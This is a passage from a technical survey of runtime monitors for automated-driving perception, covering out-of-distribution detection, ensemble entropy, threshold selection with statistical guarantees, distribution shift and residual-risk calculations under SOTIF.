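On the Karlsruhe images, the monitor cut PSPNet's risk from 27% to the 15% limit by rejecting about one pixel in seven. On the American images in BDD100K, PSPNet could meet that limit only by rejecting all but about one pixel in 1,250, which is useless for driving. DeepLab would have needed a risk limit of almost 29% to keep half of the BDD100K pixels.

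The monitor was worst at detecting errors where the network made the most of them. In Mucsányi and colleagues' tests, the same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. On several of the datasets, PSPNet's risk rose as the threshold became stricter, because the monitor rejected correct pixels before wrong ones. PSPNet had the highest IoU on Cityscapes, so performance on familiar roads was a poor predictor of which network would cope with unfamiliar ones.

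The datasets and the thresholds complicate the comparison in opposite directions. Some of the apparent errors come from the labels. A2D2, for instance, has a separate class for drivable cobblestones, which a network trained on Cityscapes classifies as road. BDD100K uses the same classes as Cityscapes, but some of its cameras do not face forwards. Henriksson and colleagues chose the thresholds separately for each image, between its smallest and largest distance. They acknowledge that a car could not do this while driving, so the results are the best the monitor could achieve.

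They call a dataset in-distribution if some threshold meets the example requirement. By this rule, the KITTI-360 validation set is in-distribution for the two networks in the table but OOD for the smaller DeepLab network, which reached only 46% coverage. All three were trained on the same Cityscapes images. The result therefore depends on how well the particular network performs, which makes the rule closer to Guérin and colleagues' model scope than to novelty.

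### A single strange object

Much of area 3 consists of ordinary streets that contain one unexpected thing, whereas changing the city changes the whole image. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) argues that judging the whole image at once may be too coarse for driving, and adapts OOD scores to individual pixels so that a car could treat a group of flagged pixels as an unknown object. Henriksson also mentions Fishyscapes, a benchmark for this task that combines Cityscapes with Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles on the road. Researchers can use the benchmark to test whether a network trained on Cityscapes flags objects for which it has no class.

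A common score for such tests is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar pixels. Because the unfamiliar objects are so small, this rate can be low even when most of the flagged pixels are false alarms. Suppose a lost tyre covers 2,000 of the roughly 2.1 million pixels in a Cityscapes image, and the monitor has a false alarm rate of 5%. It then flags 1,900 pixels of the tyre and about 105,000 pixels of ordinary street, so fewer than 2% of the flagged pixels belong to the tyre.

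The 2019 paper also proposes MaxIoU, the highest IoU between the flagged region and the true object over all thresholds. In the example, the IoU at 95% detection is under 2%. A stricter threshold that flags 1,400 pixels of the tyre and 600 other pixels gives an IoU of 1,400/2,600, or 54%. MaxIoU is a much better measure of whether the car could locate the object, but it relies on a threshold that the tester picks after seeing the ground truth.

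Both measures count pixels rather than objects. If one test image contains a nearby sofa covering 19,000 pixels and another contains a distant tyre covering 1,000, a monitor that flags all of the sofa and none of the tyre has found 95% of the unfamiliar pixels. Distant objects cover few pixels, but they are the ones the car still has time to brake for.

### What SMIRK's autoencoder rejected

Borg and colleagues use an autoencoder as SMIRK's monitor and flag inputs with a high reconstruction error. They first gave it the whole camera image. This showed promise for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but an odd object on the road changed the score too little. They then gave it only the contents of each box the detector had drawn, stretched to a standard shape, which worked much better.

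Spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids crossing the simulated road represented unknown objects. The simulator also had eight types of pedestrian. The developers trained the networks on a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business-casual clothes, and reserved a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker for the final test. These are the results for the 158,066 test images within 80 metres.

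| | Detector alone | Detector and autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

The autoencoder rejected every geometric shape. Most of the remaining false detections were inaccurate boxes around distant children, for whom braking would have been right. Without the autoencoder, SMIRK exceeded its limit of one false detection per thousand images. With it, SMIRK met that limit. The miss rate at under 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still within the 7% allowed.

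Most of the additional misses involved the road worker. Borg and colleagues report results separately for men, women and children, and the road worker is the only man in the final test. The figures below cover all distances, with about 69,300 images for each type of pedestrian.

| Pedestrian | Missed by the detector | Missed with the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
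| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male road worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The detector recognised the road worker almost every time, although it had never been trained on his clothes. The autoencoder rejected about 4% of these correct detections, probably because his clothes were new to it too. He accounts for 92% of the pedestrian detections it wrongly discarded. As in the bear costume case where the network is right and the monitor is wrong, the monitor rejects a correct result, and here that error removes a person from the car's view. The autoencoder discarded 1.8% of correct detections within 80 metres in the final test, compared with only 0.02% in an earlier test with a casually dressed woman and a man in business-casual clothes.

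SMIRK never rechecks an object it has rejected, so if it rejected a person in the first image it checked, it would not brake for them. Borg and colleagues also ran 25 complete scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started no more than 20 metres from the car. Only four of the 25 scenarios involved the road worker, too few to reveal a failure that occurs about once in 25 approaches.

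The shapes were also not entirely new to the system. The development images included cylinders, which the detector needed to learn to tell people from shapes. Borg and colleagues set the autoencoder's threshold so that it rejected roughly as many validation images as there were outliers among them. A cone looks more like a cylinder than a person, so this form of novelty was relatively easy to detect. Even so, the autoencoder was unreliable at close range, where it had few training examples, and the developers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

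Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a detector might handle unfamiliar clothing better if it looked for faces instead of whole bodies, since faces change less. This could help detect the road worker when he is near and facing the car. But at 50 metres his face covers only a few pixels, and a bear costume would hide it.

### Objects without a box

SMIRK's monitor can only remove detections, so it can prevent ghost braking but cannot recover any of the 210 pedestrians the detector missed within 80 metres. Any monitor that scores boxes has the same limit, because an object without a box has no score. Segmentation does not have this gap, since every pixel has an output and therefore a score.

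The gap can also distort test results. Suppose a car encounters ten dangerous objects that its detector is likely to get wrong. The detector draws boxes around six of them and misses the other four, and the monitor flags five of the six boxes. If the test counts only boxes, the monitor's detection rate is 83%, even though it flagged only half of the dangerous objects the car encountered.

Henriksson describes experiments with partly hidden pedestrians, in which he and his co-authors used a monitor to score each box from a YOLO detector by its class probabilities. A specialised second network examined the boxes that the monitor rejected, which improved the results. This method recovers pedestrians whom the detector boxed with low confidence, but not those for whom it produced no box.

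Developers could lower the confidence threshold so that the detector keeps more doubtful boxes for the monitor to check, but it would then also keep many more boxes that contain no object. They could also use another sensor, as SMIRK does with its radar, or run several detectors and treat an object that only some of them detect as suspicious.

### SOTIF entropy

In *SOTIF Entropy*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2022) took the last of these approaches and connected it to the software that plans the car's path. Their example is a street cleaner whose striped, brightly coloured uniform resembles a traffic cone. A car can safely pass close to a cone because cones don't move. If the car mistakes the cleaner for a cone, it may pass just as closely while the cleaner steps sideways.

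They trained five copies of a YOLO detector on 70,000 street images and 270 images of traffic cones, with different random seeds. For each camera image, an algorithm groups boxes that overlap and have the same label, and treats each group as one object. It averages the networks' probabilities for each of the 11 classes and adds up the entropies:

*E* = −Σ_c [*p*_c log *p*_c + (1 − *p*_c) log(1 − *p*_c)]

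The sum treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question, because this detector can give an object several labels at once. The second step raises the value if some of the networks missed the object:

*E** = *E* × (1 + 0.1 × (5 − *d*))

Here *d* is the number of networks that detected the object. Values of *E** below 1.2 count as low, and values above 1.6 count as high. Suppose the average probabilities are 0.7 for a person, 0.3 for a cone and 0 for everything else. With natural logarithms, *E* is 1.22. If all five networks detected the object, *E** is also 1.22, which is medium. If only one did, *E** is 1.71, which is high.

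The planner surrounds each object with a zone that the car tries to avoid, and the entropy determines the zone's size.

| Entropy | Zone around the object |
|---|---|
| Low | The normal size for its class: 15 m long and 1.5 m wide for a person, 8 m and 0.5 m for a cone |
| Medium | The size for a person, whatever the class |
| High | The size for a person plus a margin, 23 m long and 2.5 m wide |

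A false alarm therefore makes the car pass an object at a greater distance than necessary, which is much less serious than SMIRK's emergency stop. On roads with enough room, the planner can work with a monitor that raises more false alarms.

Peng and colleagues filmed a person in a cleaner's uniform on a real road. The entropy was low while he stood upright, and tended to be high when he bent or squatted with his back to the camera and the detector misclassified him as a cone. In one video of 538 frames, the warnings were correct 97.7% of the time. They also tested the method on PeSOTIF, a set of more than 1,000 images with about 4,000 objects, chosen because rain, snow, airborne particles, poor light or unusual objects make them difficult. The method identified perceptual risk with 90.0% accuracy and a false alarm rate of 10.8%.

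If that false alarm rate applied independently to each of four harmless objects in an image, about 37% of such images would contain at least one false alarm. The rate is probably lower in ordinary traffic, because PeSOTIF consists of difficult images. But rain, snow and poor light are well-known triggering conditions, so most of the images test area 2 rather than area 3.

Running five networks at once was practical. On the graphics processor of a test vehicle's computer, the ensemble processed about 30 live camera images a second, three times the rate that SMIRK requires.

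Peng and colleagues tested the planner by connecting real control hardware to a simulated car travelling at 54 km/h towards a cleaner near the middle of the lane. They compared the planner with an ordinary one that uses only the detector's labels.

| Label and entropy | Ordinary planner | Planner with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Person, then cone; high | Begins to swerve, then returns to the middle of the lane | Completes the swerve |
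| Cone, then person; high | Drives straight past the cleaner | Completes the swerve |
| Person; high | Swerves | Swerves earlier and further |
| Person; low | Swerves | Much the same |

The first two cases show a benefit, because the car gave the cleaner room despite the wrong label. But the experiment did not test a wrong label with low entropy, which is the case that matters most for premise 3. If all five networks confidently labelled the cleaner a cone, the car would drive past him as if he were a cone. The experiment also did not test an object that no network detects, which would get no zone.

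The detector has classes for vehicles, people, signs, lights and cones, but none for animals. These networks would therefore probably either classify a person in a bear costume as a person or not detect them. If even one of the five networks drew a box, the penalty could alert the planner, which is an advantage over a monitor for a single detector. The penalty would not help if all five had learned to ignore brown, furry shapes, because the road would then appear empty to the planner.

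Other researchers also pass uncertainty to the controller. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) uses a deep ensemble to estimate how reliable a cruise control system's perception is under adversarial attack and on OOD inputs. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) applies an ensemble to the driving policy itself and trains the policy to avoid the worst outcomes instead of optimising the average. The less reliable the policy appears, the more a separate safety layer corrects its actions. Both approaches still depend on disagreement between networks.

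### Takeovers and crashes on public roads

Companies that test automated cars in California must report when a human takes over. Peng and colleagues report that about 90% of 3,695 takeovers from 2020 were due to SOTIF problems in the software. Perception accounted for 14% of these problems, planning for 35%, and predicting what other road users would do for 3%. The percentages are rough, because a takeover is not a crash and the companies assign the causes themselves, but they suggest that even a perfect perception monitor would have addressed only a minority of the problems.

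Two fatal crashes show what such a monitor would have had to detect. In 2016, a Tesla's perception system failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. Peng and colleagues add that similar cars later hit three more white trucks. If the system simply saw no object there, a monitor that scores detected objects would have had nothing to flag. In 2018, a test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit a person crossing the road with a bicycle at night. According to Peng and colleagues, the decision-making system did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk and did not respond properly to fluctuating perception results. An entropy score can detect fluctuation, so a monitor might have raised a flag, but the car would still have needed a planner that acted on it.

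### Which shifts the monitors caught

The tests differ too much to rank the methods by their results, since some count images, some pixels and some boxes. The tests can still be compared by what they used as the unknown and how much the methods had to reject.

| Stand-in for the unknown | Outcome | What the monitor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Caught with most networks, badly missed with VGG16 | 0.5% to almost 100% of familiar images at 95% detection |
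| New classes in small photographs | Caught only with many false alarms | 46–72% of familiar images at 95% detection |
| Geometric shapes on a simulated road | All caught | 1.8% of correctly detected pedestrians within 80 m |
| Another German city | Requirement met with two of three networks | 7–14% of all pixels for those two |
| American and Israeli roads | Requirement not met | Over 99% of all pixels |
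| Difficult street images (PeSOTIF) | 90.0% accuracy | 10.8% false alarm rate |

Monitors are most reliable when the whole image changes or an object looks unlike anything in the training data. Henriksson reports that an autoencoder could distinguish foggy scenes from clear ones on a simulated motorway. But as he and his co-authors moved from small photographs to realistic road images, the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs became more similar, and methods that had worked well often needed considerable retuning.

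The false alarm rate also depended heavily on which ordinary things the test contained. SMIRK's rate rose roughly ninetyfold between two tests on the same simulated road, mainly because one of the pedestrians was dressed for road work. Real streets contain far more kinds of clothing than a simulator with eight pedestrians, so a low false alarm rate in one dataset is weak evidence that the rate will be low in another.

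## Choosing a threshold and using it under new conditions

Developers must choose a threshold before a monitor's score can affect a car. Premise 4 of the argument for a monitor requires a threshold that catches most dangerous cases and flags so few harmless ones that the car can respond to every flag. Such a threshold is hard to find because dangerous errors are rare.

Suppose one frame in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, and a monitor catches 95% of these frames with a false alarm rate of 5%. A million frames, or about 28 hours of driving at ten frames a second, would include 100 dangerous ones. The monitor would flag 95 of them, along with about 50,000 harmless frames. About one flag in 530 would be correct, and there would be a false alarm about every two seconds. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% while the monitor still caught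 95% of the dangerous frames. This hypothetical monitor is much better than the detectors that Li and colleagues tested on ImageNet, which missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images at the same 5% false alarm rate.

This problem is hard to see in tests that contain many failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector for failed runs of AI agents. When 87% of the test runs were failures, about 97–99% of its flags were correct. At one threshold, the detector caught 63% of failures and flagged 10% of successful runs. At those rates, 25% of its flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed.

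### Errors that last for several frames

Dangerous errors tend to cluster in consecutive frames, so these per-frame figures are only a rough guide. The 100 dangerous frames might come from 20 encounters of five frames each. A monitor that catches 95 of them may have missed one frame in each of five encounters and still given a warning in all 20, or it may have missed all five frames of one encounter and given no warning there.

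False alarms also cluster, so the per-frame figure can be too pessimistic. If the 50,000 false flags came from 500 ten-second stretches, each perhaps caused by a shower, the car would slow down unnecessarily every three or four minutes. That is still far too often, but much less often than every two seconds.

How long an error lasts depends on its cause. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception components, gives the example of a car that turns left because it has misjudged the speed of an oncoming vehicle. Errors caused by rain can be treated as independent from frame to frame, while an error caused by the vehicle's reflective surface recurs in every frame. Suppose 10% of frames are wrong overall, and five wrong frames in a row lead to a dangerous turn. If the errors are independent, the chance that five given frames are all wrong is 1 in 100,000. If the errors all come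 from the one vehicle in ten with a troublesome surface, the chance is 1 in 10.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the effect of such gaps in detection in a driving simulator. They replaced the perception system with a model that temporarily dropped objects, and varied the share of time an object was missing separately from the average length of the gaps. They argue that losing track of an object for a long interval may matter more than the average error over the same time.

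### Thresholds with and without examples of the threat

Developers usually choose a threshold by trying out values on recorded images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* compares four collections of images they could use for this. The "target threat" is the kind of difficult image then used to test the monitor.

| Images used to choose the threshold | Situation this represents |
|---|---|
| Familiar images only | Developers have no examples of any threat |
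| Familiar images and the target threat | Developers know what is coming |
| Familiar images and eight other threats | Developers prepare for threats in general |
| Familiar images, the target threat and the others | The target is one of many known threats |

The experiment tested 24 monitors, four for each of six image classifiers, against each of nine threats. The threats were of the same kinds as in Guérin and colleagues' tests: new classes, distortions and adversarial attacks. With four collections and two ways of picking the best threshold, this gave 1,728 results.

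Picking the best threshold was itself a problem. The researchers first maximised F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right. In 116 of 864 runs, this led to a threshold that rejected every test image. If 80% of the images used for tuning are errors, rejecting everything catches all the errors and is right 80% of the time, for an F1 of 0.89. They then either balanced the data before maximising F1 or used the *g-mean*:

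g-mean = √(share of errors caught × share of correct outputs accepted)

Thresholds chosen with examples of the target threat performed best. When each set was used with its better tuning measure, familiar images alone gave a higher g-mean than familiar images plus the eight other threats, with no significant difference in F1. Adding the target threat to the other eight made no significant difference, because its images were too small a part of the mix. The study suggests that a varied collection spreads out the scores of both right and wrong outputs, because the network handles some strongly altered images correctly but fails on some with barely visible changes.

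As the study notes, developers who have examples of a threat would normally also train the network on them. The best method is therefore available mainly where a monitor is least needed. For area 3, developers have only the familiar images. It is less clear how much worse this makes the monitor, because the study's conclusions are based on rankings and significance tests, not on the number of additional errors missed.

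The g-mean also doesn't account for how rare errors are. A threshold that catches 95% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate has a g-mean of 0.95, and one that catches 50% with a 0.01% false-alarm rate has a g-mean of 0.71. In the million frames above, the first gives about 50,000 false flags and the second about 100. A car that brakes at every flag might be safer with the second threshold.

### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

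Developers can instead fix a limit on some kind of error and look for a threshold that meets it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a general method. Let *R*(*λ*) be the true error rate with threshold *λ*, *α* the limit and *δ* an accepted probability of being misled by the data. The method finds a threshold *λ̂* for which

*P*(*R*(*λ̂*) ≤ *α*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

One version of it works as follows:

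1. Before looking at the data, list the candidate thresholds in order, starting with the one most likely to meet the limit.
2. For each candidate, calculate a *p-value*, which bounds how probable such good results would be if the true error rate were above *α*.
3. Go through the list as long as the p-value is at most *δ*, and stop at the first failure. Every candidate before that point is acceptable.

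With a limit of 10% and *δ* = 0.05, a measured error rate of 5% is enough evidence if it comes from 400 frames, but not from 100. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order matters because someone who tried a hundred and kept any that passed would probably keep some that passed by luck.

The method works with any network and any distribution of data. But the examples must be independent draws from the distribution that the system will meet in use, and the guarantee covers only the error that *R* measures. Angelopoulos and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images to set a threshold at which the OOD detector ODIN would flag at most 5% of familiar images. At that threshold, ODIN also flagged more than 99% of ImageNet images. The guarantee covers only the 5% limit. The 99% was measured on one collection of unfamiliar images, and ODIN did much worse on images from a reduced ImageNet in the extended study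 by Henriksson and colleagues.

### From near to far and from clear weather to rain

Patel and Jung used Learn then Test on a car detector for lidar data, then examined whether the chosen threshold still met its limit under other conditions. The detector is an ensemble of four networks, whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. It reports a car only if at least three of them draw overlapping boxes. Two indicators measure how uncertain a detection is:

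- The *spatial indicator* is one minus the average IoU between pairs of boxes. If the overlaps average 0.8, it is 0.2.
- The *existence indicator* is one minus the networks' average confidence, with 0 for a network that drew no box. Confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and one missing box give 0.4.

The system rejects detections above the threshold. Patel and Jung set limits on the *false acceptance proportion*, the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones in each frame, averaged over frames. They fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, and added limits of 5% and 10% for exploration.

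They selected a threshold under one condition and used it unchanged under another. They compared near with far detections, clear weather with rain, and two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with a separately trained detector. They then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance proportion from the new condition's data. The test has three possible outcomes, shown here for a limit of 10%.

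| Outcome | Position of the interval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Entirely at or below the limit | 6% to 9% |
| Not applicable | Entirely above the limit | 12% to 20% |
| Not determined | On both sides of the limit | 7% to 14% |

When Patel and Jung counted every frame as independent, 168 of 240 outcomes were either applicable or not applicable. At the 1% limit, only the spatial indicator's threshold, moved from nuScenes to KITTI, failed in all five random divisions of the data. At the 10% limit, thresholds moved to far distance or rain also failed in at least four of the five divisions.

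The following table shows how the detections changed in four of the transfers that led to failures.

| Transfer | Indicator | AUROC | Wrong detections before any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

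In rain, the false acceptance proportion at the threshold chosen for the 10% limit rose from 0.09 to 0.17, although AUROC did not fall. AUROC depends only on how well the score ranks wrong detections above correct ones, not on how many wrong ones there are. If a threshold accepts 80% of correct detections and 20% of wrong ones in any weather, an increase from 33 to 42 wrong detections in 100 raises the share of accepted detections that are wrong from about 11% to about 15%. The rest of the increase came from how the wrong detections were spread over the frames. Every frame has the same weight, so a frame whose only accepted detection is wrong counts as 100%. Rain may not explain the whole increase, because the rainy recordings also differ from the others in location and traffic.

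AUROC even improved greatly from nuScenes to KITTI. The threshold failed because scores were lower overall on KITTI, where the median for correct detections was 0.12, compared with 0.23 on nuScenes. This made the nuScenes threshold too lenient on KITTI, where it accepted about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%. Engineers who checked only AUROC would have missed both this failure and the one in rain.

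The thresholds that met the 1% limit after a transfer kept at most 29% of the correct detections, so at least 71% would never reach the software that plans the vehicle's path. A frame with no accepted detections counts as zero error, so a threshold can meet the limit by rejecting nearly everything. Thresholds selected and used under the same condition kept a median of at most 33%, so the transfer was not the main cause of these losses. The detectors were also weak. On nuScenes, where the networks had about half the usual training, their joint detections matched only 40% of the annotated cars. A better detector might keep more cars at the same limit.

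### How many recordings a limit requires

Annotated nuScenes frames are only half a second apart, so frames from one recording are not independent. Patel and Jung therefore repeated the evaluation with each recorded sequence (about 20 seconds in nuScenes) as one unit. Only 5 of the 240 outcomes were then "applicable", all at the 10% limit. None were "not applicable", and the other 235 were neither. The frame-by-frame failures are thus a reason for concern but not statistically secure evidence.

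Their minimum sample size shows why so little remained. Suppose each recording either is free of false acceptances or consists of nothing else, and the true error rate is just above the limit *α*. The probability that *n* independent recordings are all free of false acceptances is then about (1 − *α*)ⁿ. To conclude from such a perfect record that the limit holds, with an error probability of at most *δ*, developers need (1 − *α*)ⁿ ≤ *δ*. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − *α*) is negative, gives

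*n* ≥ ln(*δ*) / ln(1 − *α*)

For *α* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, this is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so they need 299 recordings. Testing the threshold on separate data takes more, because the test uses *δ*/2 for each side of its interval.

| Limit | Recordings to select a threshold | Recordings to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

These minimums assume no false acceptances. If one recording consisted only of false acceptances, the minimum of 299 would rise to 473 under an exact binomial calculation.

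The nuScenes validation data contain 24 rainy daylight scenes, which left 9 to 12 for selecting a threshold and 9 to 12 for testing it. Even with perfect results, 12 test scenes could support a limit no lower than about 22%, and 9 scenes a limit no lower than about 28%.

For a known condition such as rain, developers can collect the missing data. At 20 seconds each, the 667 recordings for a 1% limit would take less than four hours of driving, although they would have to come from many separate trips to count as independent. Patel and Jung note that even different nuScenes scenes may share a day, a vehicle and the weather. The number of recordings needed grows in proportion to 1/*α*. The calculation also applies to each condition separately, so developers cannot count recordings for a condition that nobody has identified.

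### Why the guarantees lapse

*Conformal prediction*, a related family of methods, gives the simplest example of why such guarantees do not carry over. Suppose developers sort a monitor's scores for 999 familiar images that they did not use to build it, and set the threshold at the 950th smallest. If the next image comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 5%. This reasoning assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the order in which the images arrive does not affect their joint probability. If it starts to rain and rain raises the scores, the next image is more likely to rank near the top, and the 5% limit no longer holds.

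In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) measured such a loss with data on the noise of aircraft wing sections. Their intervals were designed to contain the true value 90% of the time, and on ordinary test data they did so 90.2% of the time. When some kinds of measurement became more common in the test data, the figure fell to 82.2%, although the relationship between the inputs and the noise had not changed.

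The loss is limited if the new distribution is close to the old one. A common measure of closeness is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the loss is at most this distance. If the distance is 0.05, a 95% guarantee falls to 90%. If it is 1, as for inputs that never occurred before, there is no guarantee. According to the paper, estimating the distance is impractical without knowing the two distributions' densities, so its method instead estimates the loss from unlabelled data from the new condition.

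### Repairs and the data they need

If the developers know how much more common each kind of input has become, they can reweight their old examples. The weight of an input *x* is

*w*(*x*) = *p*_new(*x*) / *p*_old(*x*)

With the correct weights, Tibshirani and colleagues raised the 82.2% to 90.8%, though results varied more between trials because fewer examples carried most of the weight. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) explains that developers can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. They have to collect new inputs for this, but don't need to label them.

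The method works in principle for tunnel glare. If glare is a hundred times as common on a commuter's route as in the calibration images, each glare image gets a weight of 100. But a set of 100,000 calibration images might contain only one glare image, and the threshold would depend heavily on it. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights may require larger samples, and that capping them generally biases the estimated error. For the bear costume, *p*_old is zero, so the weight is undefined, and reweighting images of ordinary pedestrians cannot represent it.

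Reweighting also doesn't control how much the system rejects. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, point out that a system can satisfy an error limit by answering almost nothing, much like the thresholds that kept few cars. They therefore also require a minimum share of accepted inputs. Of 1,024 synthetic settings, they could certify both requirements in 583 with the exact weights, but in only 8 with a practical method that estimated them. They prove that when the weights are unknown, no method can succeed for every shift up to a given size, however much data it has.

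Other repairs replace the missing data with an assumption:

- Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give recent examples more weight. On Australian electricity data, this kept the intervals near their 90% target while ordinary ones fell far below it. It suits gradual change, but a person in a bear costume does not appear gradually.
- Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use a generative model to help plan a vehicle's path among pedestrians whose behaviour has changed. They add a margin for the difference between the model and reality. For an unrecorded scenario, nobody can measure how large that margin should be.

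A car could also adjust its threshold while driving. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, found that the best confidence threshold for a small person detector fell from about 0.27 on clean images to 0.05 on strongly pixelated ones. They trained a second network to estimate, from a single unlabelled image, how the detector performs at every threshold under the current conditions. Choosing the threshold this way raised the average F1 from 0.641 to 0.660, compared with 0.662 for the best fixed threshold for each condition. The method is useful for blur, noise and fog, which they simulated to train the network, but the results do not extend to disturbances they did not simulate.

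Finally, a monitor can keep adjusting its threshold after release. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested this on simulated robots. With a fixed threshold, the false alarm rate ranged from 8% to 23% across the test suites. With a threshold updated after each successful run, it stayed between 8% and 9%, except when several changes occurred together, which raised it to 19–37%. Updating after every run, including failures, made the monitor far too lenient, and in one suite it flagged only 29% of failing runs instead of 94%. The method therefore requires a reliable way to tell which runs succeeded. A simulated robot can fail hundreds of times while its threshold adapts, but on a public road some of those failures would be collisions. Once a fleet has recorded enough encounters with a new hazard to set a threshold for it, engineers can also add the hazard to their list of known hazards,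 which moves the scenario from area 3 to area 2.

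## What a monitor adds to a SOTIF safety argument

Premise 4 also requires a safe response in time. A flag protects nobody until the car or its driver acts on it, and the possible actions differ in how long they take and in what happens if the flag is false.

### From a flag to a response

ISO uses the term *fallback* for the response to a detected insufficiency. The driver or the automation continues the driving task, or the vehicle enters a *minimal risk condition*, such as standing still at the roadside. With partial automation, the driver provides the fallback and should already be watching the road. With conditional automation, the user may do something else but must be able to take over within a suitable time. With high or full automation, the system must perform the fallback itself.

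The table gives rough times for a car at 50 km/h that processes ten images a second. It assumes gentle braking at 3 m/s², hard braking at 8 m/s² and a distracted driver who needs ten seconds to take over.

| Response | Time | Distance travelled | Effect if the flag was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the output | 0.1 s | 1 m | The car may ignore a real object |
| Rely on another sensor | 0.1 s or more | 1 m or more | The car loses correct camera data |
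| Slow to 30 km/h | 1.9 s | 21 m | Delay |
| Stop gently | 4.6 s | 32 m | The car blocks the lane |
| Stop hard | 1.7 s | 12 m | The car behind may hit it |
| Hand over to the driver | 10 s | 139 m | The driver takes over for no reason |

Suppose the person in the bear costume steps into the road 40 metres ahead. A gentle stop leaves 8 metres to spare, which the car covers in about half a second, so the monitor has five frames to raise a flag. If the car brakes hard instead, the monitor has two seconds. A handover would come far too late here, but it would suit fog that thickens over several minutes.

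The car also has to choose the right response, and a flag often isn't enough to determine it. The car should brake when the network misses the person in the bear costume, but not when it mistakes the picture on the bus for a real person. A flag that means only "this output is unreliable" is the same in both cases. Discarding the output, as SMIRK does, prevents unnecessary braking for the bus but doesn't make the car brake for the person in the costume. Slowing down gently is the best general response because it is acceptable in both cases, but it may not be enough to protect the person in the costume.

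A false stop can itself be a hazard. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International gives the example of needless emergency braking in the middle of an intersection, which could lead to a side collision. Similarly, an evasive steering function that steers a car back from the oncoming lane becomes dangerous if it acts while the driver is overtaking a cyclist.

Hodge and colleagues describe newer systems that plan a fallback at runtime. One of them, FORTRESS, uses large pretrained models to plan a safe path for a robot in an unfamiliar situation. It accepts a fallback if the resulting state is not close to a known failure, so it too depends on someone having identified the relevant failures.

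### Residual risk with a monitor

Let *λ* be the rate of dangerous errors, *m* the chance that the monitor misses one, and *b* the chance that nothing else prevents the harm after a miss, such as a watchful driver. The risk from missed errors is then the product *λ* × *m* × *b*. Harm can also follow a correct flag if the response fails, with probability *r*. The total is

*R* = *λ* × *m* × *b* + *λ* × (1 − *m*) × *r*

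Suppose a car makes ten dangerous errors per million kilometres. The monitor misses 30% of them, and the driver fails to prevent a crash in half of those cases. The monitor flags the other 70%, and the response fails in 10% of those cases. Missed errors then cause 1.5 crashes per million kilometres and failed responses cause 0.7, for a total of 2.2. Without the monitor there would be 5, so the monitor prevents 2.8.

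Crashes caused by false stops reduce this benefit. If one false stop in 1,000 causes a crash, 2,800 false stops per million kilometres cancel the benefit completely. That is one false stop every 357 kilometres, or about every seven hours at 50 km/h. The calculation treats all crashes as equally severe. This assumption does not inherently favour or count against the monitor, but it could be badly wrong for a given car.

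A full estimate would include severity. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies how often each scenario occurs by the probability of a crash and by its consequences, then adds up the results over all scenarios in the ODD. Putze and colleagues multiply the rate of hazardous behaviour by the probabilities that someone can be hurt in the situation, that the people involved fail to control it, and that the injury is severe. They also derive an upper bound on the probability of harm, but it assumes that harm arises only from triggering conditions, behaviours and events that engineers have identified, so it leaves out area 3.

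### Stand-ins for area 3

For a known hazard such as tunnel glare, developers can measure *m* directly. They record a thousand tunnel exits, find the frames on which the network is dangerously wrong, and count how many the monitor missed. For area 3, they don't know what to record, so they measure *m* on a stand-in, such as a class held out of the training data, a synthetic object or a foreign city.

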